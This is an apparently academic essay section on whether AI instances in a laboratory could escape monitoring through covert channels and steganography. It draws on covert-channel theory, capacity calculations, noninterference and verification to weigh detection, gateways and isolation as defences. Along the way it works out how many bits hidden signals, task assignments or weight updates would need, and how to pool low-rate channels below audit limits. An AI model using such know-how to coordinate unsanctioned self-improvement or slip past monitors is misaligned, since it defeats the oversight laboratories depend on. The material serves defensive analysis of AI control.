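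The distinction is not perfectly neat, because Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and steps in when necessary. The army of readers would belong in this category. Active oversight requires that the person understand the system and be able to intervene before the harm happens, and they think it fails in some cases. For example, a car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise. They also argue that people can't meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because often even the software's developers don't know what a change will do.

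They accept much of what step 2 claims about human limits. But nobody has to watch a fuel injector, because engineers build in limits on what it can do beforehand. The monitoring argument leaves out this kind of control when it goes from "people cannot keep up" to "people cannot stop it".

Manheim and Homewood would object that a laboratory can rely on limits set in advance alone only if its designers can formally describe the system and all the relevant situations. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent. This is a serious obstacle to a rule like "do nothing harmful", but a smaller one for "no instance may write to the weights file", because the designers need to describe only the routes to that file. No such simple rule is available for shared notes and ordinary code, because instances have to change them in order to work.

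Reviewing actions afterward can make up for weak control when people can undo the damage, for example by restoring an old copy of a memory file. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the payment. They consider such review insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI, which may be irreversible.

### Does failure to predict mean failure to stop?

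Yampolskiy argues that people cannot monitor advanced AI well enough to predict its new capabilities. Several of his reasons are good. Models acquire skills that nobody specifically trained them for, and developers may discover one only when somebody happens to enter the right prompt. Some researchers reply that smaller models already had these skills in a weaker form. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with skills that nobody tests for. He also points out that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, and that the only way to learn what some complex processes will do is to run them step by step.

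Even if all of this is true, people can stop a system without predicting what it will do, as the guard does by cutting the power. They can interrupt a process even when there is no shortcut for predicting any of its steps. Yampolskiy himself quotes a proposal under which a developer keeps reassessing a system after release and "at any time, could adjust or terminate the deployment".

*Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, opens with a better argument from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1959 that the power to change a machine's course is not enough, because people may lack the information that would lead them to consider using it.

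*Regulating AI Agents* raises the same difficulty about emergency stops. An automatic kill-switch responds to certain events, which somebody must foresee and specify. People often can't do that for agents in novel situations. Restoring an earlier version requires a known safe state, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems. The paper calls the assumptions behind this requirement naive, because people may be unable to follow an agent's behaviour in real time or to halt and reverse what it does.

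For self-improvement, though, some triggers are easy to name, such as an attempt to overwrite the weights or a training job that nobody approved. A laboratory can stop either without knowing what the resulting model would be able to do. It can also end every run at a fixed hour unless a person renews it, which requires no trigger or prediction. That would interrupt harmless work too, and notes left in shared files would survive.

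Prediction matters much more when the unforeseen ability could let the system prevent a shutdown. If the system can persuade the person at the switch not to use it, or copy itself elsewhere first, the laboratory will find out too late. Yampolskiy's argument is strong here, because the laboratory would need to know about the ability before relying on the switch.

Prediction also matters when people can't detect a change afterwards. Yampolskiy cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on *backdoors*, hidden flaws that let someone who knows a secret key alter a model's answers. They showed that, in certain models, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model's code. In some cases, the trainer can do this while using the prescribed data and training method, by controlling only the random choices made during training. The result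 concerns models that sort inputs into categories, and it doesn't show that an AI instance could do the same to a large successor. But if an instance could, people would have to prevent the tampering during training, because inspecting the finished model would not reveal it.

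## What is a covert channel, and how much can it carry?

People who watched every instance could still miss hidden messages between instances. According to step 4 of the monitoring argument, such messages would be enough to carry self-improvement forward. Whether that is true depends on how many bits a hidden path can carry and how many the work requires. Computer-security researchers have studied the capacity of hidden paths since the 1970s.

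### The confinement problem

In the early 1970s, many people often shared one large computer, and a customer might run a program that belonged to somebody else. Suppose the program calculates the customer's tax. The customer has to enter their income but doesn't want the program's owner to find out what it is. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run such a program so that it cannot pass the data on.

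This is hard. The program could write the income into a file that the owner reads later, or send the owner a message. If the system blocks both, the program could hide the figure in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, and another of the owner's programs could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson sorted these paths into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can also carry extra information. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

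Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, to include storage. In Lampson's scheme, a message hidden in a shared research file would be a misuse of a legitimate channel. Today people call that steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking content so that nobody notices it is there. The labels matter little for step 4, because a bit counts the same whichever path it takes.

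Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation. A program that keeps nothing between runs and never calls another program cannot leak, but he thought this rule "quite impractical". An AI instance under this rule could not read the code repository or save a result, so the laboratory would get no research from it. He also proposed that the customer decide in advance exactly what goes into the bill and how heavily the program may load the machine. Enforcing these limits can mean slowing the program down, which may be expensive. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the cheaper option of limiting how much the covert channels can carry.

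In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) brought the confinement problem into the debate on AI, replacing the untrusted program with an AI system.

Lampson was worried about secrets getting out. The monitoring argument is about messages that change what another instance does, which the classic theory also covers. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of an accounts program that prints cheques. If the program contains hidden malicious code, a user with no authority over payments could use a covert channel to make it print cheques that nobody should receive.

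According to the guide, a channel is also covert only in relation to a rule. If the rules let two programs exchange messages, their messages are authorised, whatever they contain. Instances that can write freely to a laboratory's shared files therefore have little need for covert channels, since a plain note would work just as well if no human reads it. The capacity limits of covert channels matter only once somebody restricts or reads the ordinary traffic.

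### Storage channels and timing channels

*Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a note on the Multics operating system, describes the classic storage channel. Two programs that never open each other's files share a disk that is almost full. The sender fills the disk to send a 1 or leaves space free to send a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by checking whether the disk is full.

In the textbook timing channel, two programs take turns on a shared processor, so one has to wait while the other runs. At agreed moments the sender either runs or stays idle, and the receiver works out which from how long it had to wait. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines a storage channel as one where the receiver gets different answers that all take the same time, and a timing channel as one where it gets the same answer after different delays. Gligor says there is no fundamental difference between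 the two in theory, and a channel can often be converted from one type to the other.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that exploiting a covert channel may take two malicious programs, one to feed data in and another to reconstruct it. The programs also need a shared code and a way to stay synchronized.

Gligor calculates the speed of one covert channel on an IBM PS/2, a personal computer of the late 1980s. Each bit took about 3 milliseconds to set and 12 to read, plus 6 for the machine to switch from one program to the other and back. The total of 21 milliseconds per bit gives a rate of about 47 bits per second. Another channel on the same machine carried only about half a bit per second, because the operations it relied on were slow. Faster machines can shorten all of these steps, so covert channels on modern hardware can be faster than these.

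### Capacity

Other programs also use the disk and the processor, so some bits arrive wrong. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) provides the mathematics for dealing with these errors. A channel's capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably. It equals the information sent per second minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, when the channel is used in the way that makes this difference largest.

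Shannon's example is a channel that sends 1,000 zeros and ones per second, of which 1 in 100 arrives flipped. About 990 digits per second arrive correctly, but the channel carries fewer than 990 bits per second because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If half the digits arrived flipped, the channel would carry no information. Half would still be right, but the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

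The correct deduction for an error rate *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per digit. A channel that sends *r* digits per second then has a capacity of *r* × (1 − *H*(*p*)). With 1 per cent errors, *H* is 0.081, so Shannon's channel carries 919 bits per second.

The same formula gives the following results for a much slower channel that sends one digit per second.

| Digits that arrive wrong | Capacity in bits per second | Time for a 1,000-bit message |
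|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 0.92 | 18 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 0.53 | 31 minutes |
| 25 per cent | 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 49 per cent | 0.0003 | 40 days |
| 50 per cent | 0 | Never |

Noise therefore slows a covert channel but stops it only if the output becomes completely unrelated to the input. Lampson likewise pointed out that if a program has any effect on the machine's speed, however small, a suitable code will get the message through. The times in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the best codes approach capacity only on long messages.

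Defenders can deliberately add noise or slow the channel down, but either can inconvenience honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which 15 users must all agree before an update goes through. A dishonest user can signal 1 to the person requesting the update by refusing and 0 by agreeing, and random refusals by the 13 others add noise to the signal. If every user refuses at random 10 per cent of the time, the formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1, but an honest update then needs almost five attempts on average. At 20 per cent, capacity is only 0.03 bits per attempt, and an honest update needs about 28 attempts.

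Some defences slow a system much less. Gligor reports that "fuzzy time", which blurs the clocks available to programs, slowed one VAX computer system by only 5 to 6 per cent.

### How much leakage was acceptable?

The Orange Book, a standard for secure computers that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985, includes guidelines on how fast a covert channel may be. A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary terminal could display it.

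Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, mainly because many slow channels were part of a system's basic design, and removing them would have been expensive or made the system slower. Where possible, the system was supposed to be able to record the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second, or one bit every ten seconds, so that administrators could investigate. Gligor points out that the standard required systems to be able to keep these records but did not require anyone to keep them.

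Gligor doubts that the same limits suit every system, and gives two examples. In the first, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. Through a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a spy would need about three and a half minutes per image and would get less than 0.2 per cent of the collection in an hour. Gligor considers that threat negligible, since an audit would very probably catch such long use. In the second, a computer creates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. At only 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes and is useless for most of the session. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, five million times lower than the rate in the first example.

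The acceptable rate therefore depends on the length of a harmful message and how long it stays useful. We can't use the Orange Book's numbers to determine whether a covert channel between AI instances is dangerous.

### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run average, and Moskowitz and Kang show how misleading that can be. They imagine a channel that carries its first bit in 1 tick of a clock, its second in 2 ticks, its third in 4, and so on, with the time doubling for each bit. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer. By Shannon's definition, the capacity is exactly zero. Yet the channel carries 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. If 4 bits are enough to do harm, the zero is no comfort. (A 30-bit message would take more than a billion ticks.)

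They therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system decide how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy. For example, they might require that no 10-bit message get out within an hour with more than 60 per cent accuracy. If the information becomes more sensitive, they can tighten these limits, though this reduces performance somewhat.

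An AI agent can do harm with a very short message. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's customer but supposes that the program and its owner can both reason. Unlike an ordinary program, a reasoning agent can choose to leak the most damaging fact in the customer's record, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the owner would expect it to pick that fact, the agent only has to send yes or no, so a strict limit on bits may do almost nothing to limit harm.

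Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link between bits and harm: the sender does not choose strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same fact, or the channel carries less than the most harmful fact requires. Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits.

In some studies, language models settle on shared conventions without discussing them. However, Schroeder de Witt describes the evidence on whether separate agents can agree on compatible hidden codes as preliminary. Success seems to depend on repeated contact, common knowledge and materials both agents can see. Instances of one model have plenty of common knowledge because they have the same weights.

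A more important difference between the loan example and self-improvement is that the harm from the loan is complete once the owner knows the answer. A short signal to begin a forbidden experiment can be enough to start self-improvement without being enough to carry it out, because some instance must still run the experiment, which takes computing, access and time.

### What self-improvement would have to send

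A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it through a covert channel would take about 250,000 years at 1 bit per second, or about 2,500 years at 100 bits per second. A 1,000-bit message, enough for about 20 words of plain text, would take 17 minutes at 1 bit per second.

Several other things that instances might send fall between these extremes. The table assumes 17 bits per token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Compressed text would take fewer bits.

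| What has to pass | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal that means "now" | 1 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| A choice from 1,024 messages agreed in advance | 10 | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A short instruction | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| A 500-token note | 8,500 | 2.4 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| A compact update of 10 million numbers to a model's weights | 80 million | 2.5 years | 9 days |
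| Fine-tuning data of 100 million tokens | 1.7 billion | 54 years | 6.5 months |
| All the weights | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

A channel that the Orange Book would have accepted in most settings could therefore carry a useful trick from one instance to another in an afternoon. That is enough to share improvements to notes, prompts and other parts of the scaffold, and to divide up work. Picking one of 1,000 instances takes 10 bits, and picking one of 1,024 tasks from an agreed list takes another 10. A message assigning a task to every instance would therefore be 20,000 bits long and take about five and a half hours to send at 1 bit per second.

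Research results are often short too, even when the research is long. The final score of a 40,000-game chess test fits in 17 bits. If instances of an AI system split the testing, each would have very little to report.

Sending a model's full weights, however, would require a very fast covert channel. Changes to a model can be much smaller than the model, as the compact update in the table shows, but the full weights would take three months to send even at a million bits per second. An ordinary network connection of a billion bits per second could carry them in just over two hours, so a laboratory worried about someone copying its weights should guard its ordinary connections first.

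But the weights and most of the training data are already on the laboratory's computers, and a training job reads them over the internal network, so self-improvement inside the laboratory doesn't require anyone to smuggle them. The hidden message only has to contain what the instances can't write openly, such as a plan, a choice or a test result. The large files can travel in plain view as part of work that looks normal.

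This supports step 4 but also exposes its weak point. A covert channel can hide an agreement to train a successor or fine-tune a model, but it can't hide the computing involved. For routes that need heavy computing, people could look for that activity without intercepting any messages. Notes and small scaffold changes may leave little to detect besides the messages. Step 4 is most plausible for these routes, which need little computing and may or may not be enough for RSI on their own.

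Two instances with the same weights and the same files might arrive at the same plan without communicating, and limiting a channel's capacity can't prevent this kind of coordination. Shannon observed, similarly, that nobody has to transmit the digits of π from one machine to another, because the second machine can calculate them. In practice the instances' tasks differ, and there is usually some randomness in what they write, so they would often arrive at different plans. But the more they have in common, the fewer bits they need to exchange to coordinate.

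### More instances, more channels

The figures so far are for a single channel. If 1,000 instances each had a separate channel of 1 bit per second to the same outside receiver, together they could send 1,000 bits per second. Sending the full weights would then take about 250 years instead of 250,000. A million instances could send them in about three months.

The number of possible connections between instances grows even faster. *N* instances form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 instances form 499,500 pairs. If every pair had its own channel of 1 bit per second, the channels could carry almost half a million bits per second in total.

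That is an upper limit, and the real total could be far lower. If all 1,000 instances used one shared disk or processor, their signals would interfere with each other, and the total might not grow at all. Gligor notes that parallel channels bring the full gain only if the senders and receivers run at the same time on different processors; otherwise they have to take turns.

Sending the same message to many instances takes no more capacity than sending it to one. Any number of receivers can watch the same disk, so a single bit meaning "now" can reach all 1,000 instances at once. Sending each instance a different task takes longer as the number of instances grows, unless the number of separate channels grows too.

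Channels that each stay within a limit can still carry a lot of information together. Suppose each of 1,000 channels carries 0.09 bits per second. Each is below the rate at which, under the Orange Book, a system should be able to keep records, but together they carry 90 bits per second, enough to send a 1,000-bit message in about 11 seconds. According to Gligor, the Orange Book did not require or recommend adding channels together, but anyone assessing the threat to a particular system needs to do so. The combined rate is the relevant figure for a laboratory with many copies of one AI model.

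Time limits can reduce the number of bits that get through, which is at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the time available. If a laboratory ends every run after eight hours, an instance with a channel of 1 bit per second can receive at most 28,800 bits per run, or about 1,700 tokens. The time limit works only if the next instance starts afresh. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one run to the next, and a shared memory file breaks that condition by design. Messages can then build up over weeks, so even a slow channel may carry enough.

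Setting such a limit also requires knowing which channels exist. Lampson thought the number of channels in any one system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method would find them all even in a moderately complex system.

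## Can hidden communication be detected or ruled out?

Step 3 of the monitoring argument, that instances can communicate unseen, is a stronger claim than Lampson's doubt that every channel can be found. A laboratory might try to recognise hidden messages among ordinary ones, or build its computers so that no hidden message can pass between instances. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both approaches.

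### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) dates the open scientific study of hidden messages to a problem that the mathematician Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter, and if he finds a code he will put them both in solitary confinement. Encryption won't help, because a letter the warden can't read would make him suspicious. They need letters that look ordinary but contain the plan.

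Simmons found a hidden channel in a real proposed disarmament scheme known as the missile shell game. According to the blog post *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the scheme was never used, and Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than the flaw.

In the AI laboratory, the instances are the prisoners, the shared files are the letters and the monitor is the warden.

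### How much can reading the letters reveal?

The warden's chances depend on how much letters with a hidden message differ from innocent ones. As Hopper and colleagues explain, the cryptographer Christian Cachin measured this difference by *relative entropy*. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the letter *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Then

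*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ (*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible letter. *D* is zero if both senders write each letter equally often, and it grows as their habits diverge. For comparison, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 56 per cent of the time have a *D* of about 0.01 bits per toss.

Suppose the warden raises a false alarm on a fraction α of innocent letters and misses a fraction β of the guilty ones. Whatever test he uses, the two rates must satisfy

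α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ *D*.

This is because sorting letters into two piles can't create evidence that the letters didn't contain. If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the formula becomes β ≥ 2⁻ᴰ. With *D* at 0.01 bits, he misses at least 99.3 per cent of hidden messages.

Tolerating some false alarms helps only a little. If he wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent letters, the formula implies that he can catch at most about 8 per cent of the letters with hidden messages. He would catch 5 per cent of them by flagging the same share of all letters at random.

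A long correspondence is much riskier for the prisoners than a single letter. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so 1,000 letters at 0.01 bits each give a total *D* of 10 bits. The guaranteed miss rate then falls to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. To keep the total at 0.01 bits, the prisoners would have to reduce the relative entropy of each letter by a factor of 1,000, to 0.00001 bits.

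The lower figure means that the formula no longer guarantees the prisoners protection, not that the warden will catch 99.9 per cent of such correspondences. To detect them reliably, he has to know what letters look like both with and without hidden messages. The two coins are easy to tell apart in this way. If he tosses one of them 1,000 times and calls it biased at 530 heads or more, he will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, whichever coin it is. Letters are harder because he may have no sample of those with hidden messages. Real letters are also rarely independent, since each one answers the last.

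An AI laboratory could run its model many times on the same task and learn fairly well what innocent output looks like. Hidden messages that left even a slight statistical trace would then risk detection over thousands of files. But if *D* is exactly zero, 1,000 letters contain no more evidence than one. Detection therefore depends on whether the prisoners can get *D* to zero, or close enough that no practical test can tell the difference.

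### Messages that no practical test can find

Hopper and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, prisoners can hide messages in their letters without the warden detecting them. The main assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The prisoners must also share a secret key, and the sender must be able to draw perfect samples of innocent letters. Under these conditions, no efficient warden can tell letters with a hidden message from innocent ones noticeably better than by guessing.

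In symbols, let *k* be the length of the key. The warden's *advantage* is

| Pr(alarm, given hidden messages) − Pr(alarm, given innocent letters) |.

The theorem is that this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *k*. If he flags 5 per cent of letters without hidden messages, he will also flag almost exactly 5 per cent of letters with them. Reading thousands more letters doesn't help him much, because the advantages from each letter still add up to a negligible total.

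The proof assumes a strong warden. He knows the whole system except the key, has read all the earlier letters and can draw as many innocent samples as he likes. He may also choose the hidden message himself and then try to tell whether it is there. If the proof's assumptions hold, an AI laboratory will not solve the problem by studying innocent output more closely.

Hopper and colleagues stress that their proofs apply only if the sender can sample ordinary traffic perfectly, and they call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions in practice. A person asked for a fresh, independent sample of ordinary letters probably couldn't produce one, and a real warden would take advantage of that. The sender can't avoid the requirement, because Hopper and colleagues also proved that anyone who can hide messages securely in some kind of traffic must be able to imitate that traffic.

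A laboratory can check how a language model's words were chosen, which a warden cannot do with a prisoner's. The random draws that pick each word usually happen in surrounding software that the laboratory controls, so it can record them, run the instance again and check that nothing else altered the text. This weakens the advantage that models might seem to have over people in meeting the requirement because they are built to imitate text. The check would not reveal whether the model's own preferences among words carried a hidden message.

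The secret key may be a smaller obstacle, because *Public-Key Steganography*, which Hopper co-wrote, gives protocols for two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret. These protocols also rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and no such protocol can work against a warden with unlimited computing power. The theorems concern what some sender could do, and Schroeder de Witt noted that the evidence on whether separate language-model agents can settle on a compatible hidden code is still preliminary.

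If such a sender knows innocent traffic only through samples and draws *t* of them for each block of text, it can hide at most about log₂ *t* bits in the block. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. Senders with more detailed knowledge of the traffic can sometimes hide more. The amount hidden also can't exceed the unpredictability of the innocent text, so nothing can be hidden in a report that always has the same wording.

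### A warden who edits

During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out anything that looked like sensitive information, such as long strings of digits. Hopper and colleagues report that many also deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, which can destroy a hidden message even if the censor never detects it.

How much hidden information gets past the warden depends on how freely he may edit. For each possible replacement letter, the rules let him exchange some fraction of innocent letters for it. Let δ be the largest such fraction. Hopper and colleagues proved that a general-purpose hiding system can reliably get at most about log₂ (1/δ) bits per letter past him. That is 10 bits if δ is 1/1,024 and 1 bit if δ is one half. If he may replace every letter with the same standard one, δ is 1 and no hidden information gets through.

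A laboratory can do much better by altering reports to remove hidden messages than by reading the reports to find them. A gateway that reduced every test report to "passed" or "failed" would destroy whatever else the report contained, without anyone having to recognise a hidden message first. It would also destroy any useful remarks. A gateway could instead reword each report but keep its meaning, which would remove only the hidden messages that depend on the wording.

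### A rule about runs that did not happen

The warden knows that any hidden message will be in the letters, but AI instances could also communicate through paths that nobody meant for communication, such as the load on a shared processor. To rule this out, the laboratory would like to prove that one instance cannot affect another at all.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave this aim its standard form, called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes the idea as a successful foundation for military security policies and for ways of verifying that systems follow them.

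In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. Write see(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if

see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w* − *G*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′. To test this for even one sequence, someone has to know what *u* would have seen if *G* had done nothing.

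Watching a single run isn't enough to tell whether one instance of an AI system can send messages to another. Suppose two systems each have instances A and B. In the first, B's screen always shows 0. In the second, it shows whichever digit A typed. If A types 0, both systems produce the same record, in which A typed 0 and B saw 0, but A can send messages to B only in the second. A watcher who has only that record must give the same verdict on both systems, and will be wrong about one. A more attentive or cleverer watcher would do no better, because the record doesn't show what would have happened if A had typed 1.

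### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, turned this observation into a general theorem about *execution monitors*, programs that watch another program step by step and stop it if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that forbid some definite bad event.

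A safety property has two features. First, whether a run passes depends only on that run. Second, a run that fails does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair it. Formally, if *p*(σ) means that the run σ passes, then whenever *p*(σ) is false, there is a number *i* such that *p*(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with the first *i* steps of σ.

A monitor can enforce the rule "never overwrite the weights file" because it is a safety property. "A's choices have no effect on B" is not a safety property, because whether information flowed from A to B in one run depends partly on what B would have seen in other runs.

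Adding more monitors of this kind doesn't overcome this limit. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce the combination of their separate rules, and a combination of safety properties is another safety property. Layers of independent monitors can still reduce ordinary mistakes. Basin et al. (2012) note that later researchers studied monitors that can not only stop a program but also insert or suppress actions, much as the censor edits letters.

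The theorem leaves the defender two options. One is to enforce a stricter rule that *is* a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. An instance that can send nothing after opening a confidential file can't send the file's contents. The monitor needs to see only one run to enforce this rule. But the rule also blocks many harmless messages, and in the extreme case it forbids the program to do anything.

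The other way to avoid this limit is to examine the program itself. Compilers and theorem provers work from a program's text and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs, so Schneider's theorem does not apply to them.

### Comparing runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a theory of rules that apply to a whole system. Let *T* be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if every run in *T* belongs to *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*). A *hyperproperty* **H** is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, and a system has it if *T* is one of those sets (*T* ∈ **H**). Every information-flow rule that Clarkson and Schneider investigated was a hyperproperty and not an ordinary property.

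Some hyperproperties are fairly easy to refute. Under one version of noninterference, two runs that start out looking the same to B must continue to look the same to B, whatever A does, so two runs are enough to expose a violation. In the screen example, the laboratory would have its evidence as soon as A typed 0 in one run and 1 in another.

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs a different share, no single run reveals the secret, but *k* runs together do. Similarly, a laboratory whose monitors judged each of its 1,000 instances separately could miss a secret split among them, even if every judgement were correct.

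They call a rule *k-safety* if *k* runs are always enough to expose a violation. For these rules they proved a useful reduction. Let *S*ᵏ stand for *k* copies of the system *S* running side by side as one larger system. For every *k*-safety rule **K** there is an ordinary safety property *K* such that

*S* satisfies **K** if and only if *S*ᵏ satisfies *K*.

Engineers can then use the well-developed methods for proving ordinary safety properties. To show that A never affects B in this two-run sense, they prove that B always observes the same thing in two copies of the system, even when A behaves differently in each.

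Other versions of noninterference are harder to refute. Systems that make random choices need a different rule, because B may see different things in two runs for reasons unrelated to A. One such rule requires that for any two possible runs there is a third possible run, with A's inputs from the first and B's view from the second. No finite set of observed runs can refute this rule, because a third run that hasn't been observed may still be possible. AI instances usually make random choices, so this rule fits them better. A laboratory could still get strong statistical evidence of interference, as with the biased coin.

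Randomness causes another problem, which Clarkson and Schneider illustrate with a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Seeing the output doesn't reveal the secret for certain, because the program could output either value whatever the secret is. If a programmer narrows the program so that it always outputs the secret bit, it does nothing the original could not do, yet it leaks the secret every time. Removing some of a safe program's behaviour can therefore make its information flow unsafe, although it can't make the program violate an ordinary property. So a laboratory could approve every possible output of an instance without having approved how the instance chose among them.

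*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys software that checks such rules. A monitor can compare a fixed number of runs as they happen or take runs one after another. The simplest method stores every earlier run and compares each new one with them. After 1,000 runs, there are a million ordered pairs to check, or a billion ordered triples for rules that involve three runs. Better algorithms avoid some of these comparisons.

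Even so, comparing actual runs can only find violations. To prove that none is possible, someone has to analyse a model of the system. This is always possible in principle for finite models, but the work grows very quickly as the rules get more complicated. Simple rules that compare any two runs, like the one about B's screen, are among the easiest to check.

### Closing the paths

If two instances, A and B, share no processor, disk, network or other resource, neither can affect what the other sees, and noninterference holds without any monitoring. Lampson called this total isolation. Research needs some sharing, but noninterference can be enforced in only one direction. A laboratory can let A's results reach B while preventing anything B does from reaching A. A could still send B instructions, but B could not reply.

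A rule can also force traffic through a gateway. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately don't assume that influence passes along a chain, so their rules can allow A to affect the gateway and the gateway to affect B, while forbidding A to affect B in any other way. If the rule holds, the laboratory only has to look for hidden messages at the gateway.

The gateway can also limit how much information passes. Suppose it lets each instance report only "passed" or "failed", once an hour at a fixed moment. One instance can then send at most 24 bits a day, so a 500-token note of 8,500 bits would take almost a year. This limit holds even if the watchers never recognise a hidden message. But if another instance can read the reports of all 1,000 instances, it can receive 1,000 bits an hour, or the whole note in eight and a half hours. Limits of this kind also can't stop a one-bit signal that means "now".

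Noise also slows a hidden channel, but it makes traffic that carries hidden messages harder to distinguish from traffic that doesn't. *D* can fall but not rise, so anyone who examines the traffic afterwards has less evidence. A laboratory that uses noise should therefore examine the traffic before adding the noise.

A laboratory can also rerun a system with different inputs to find out what would have happened, which observing a single run cannot show. In *secure multi-execution*, which Finkbeiner mentions as a use for comparing runs in parallel, the computer runs the same program several times with different confidential inputs. Suppose instance A has to read a confidential file whose contents must not reach B. The laboratory could run a second copy of A with a blank file in place of the real one and pass only that copy's output to B. Nothing in that output can depend on the real file. This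 takes about twice as much computing, and B loses any legitimate benefit of A's having read the file. It also doesn't help against a plan that A can produce without the file, since the second copy may produce it too.

### What a proof of isolation covers

A laboratory that forces all traffic through a gateway has to trust the software that keeps the instances apart. Goguen and Meseguer pointed out that this trust requires engineers to prove that the design obeys the security rule, and then that the code follows the design.

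The best-known example of both is seL4, a small *kernel*. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides which programs get memory and processor time. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. In 2013, they added a proof that the kernel, when configured correctly, prevents information from flowing between separated programs except along permitted paths.

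These proofs cover every possible run, so they provide a guarantee that, by Schneider's theorem, a monitor cannot. However, the proof of separation covers storage channels but not timing channels. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that the system is configured correctly. If the configuration lets two programs communicate, the proof does not restrict what they write to each other.

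Such proofs can miss timing channels because they cover only what their mathematical model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that everything a user learns from the system is part of the model's output. They acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways, which they don't try to describe. If the model leaves out how long an answer takes, the system can have a working timing channel even though the proof is correct. Engineers can add time to the model, but then they need an accurate description of how the hardware behaves, down to the memory that processors share.

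A large AI cluster has thousands of chips, along with network equipment, drivers and scheduling software, and a proof about one small kernel covers very little of this. But not all of it needs a proof. If groups of instances run on physically separate machines connected only through a small gateway, most of the software inside each group can't affect the other groups, whatever it does. The proof then has to cover the gateway, and someone has to make sure no other connection exists. Instances in the same group could still exchange hidden messages.

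### Impossible or expensive?

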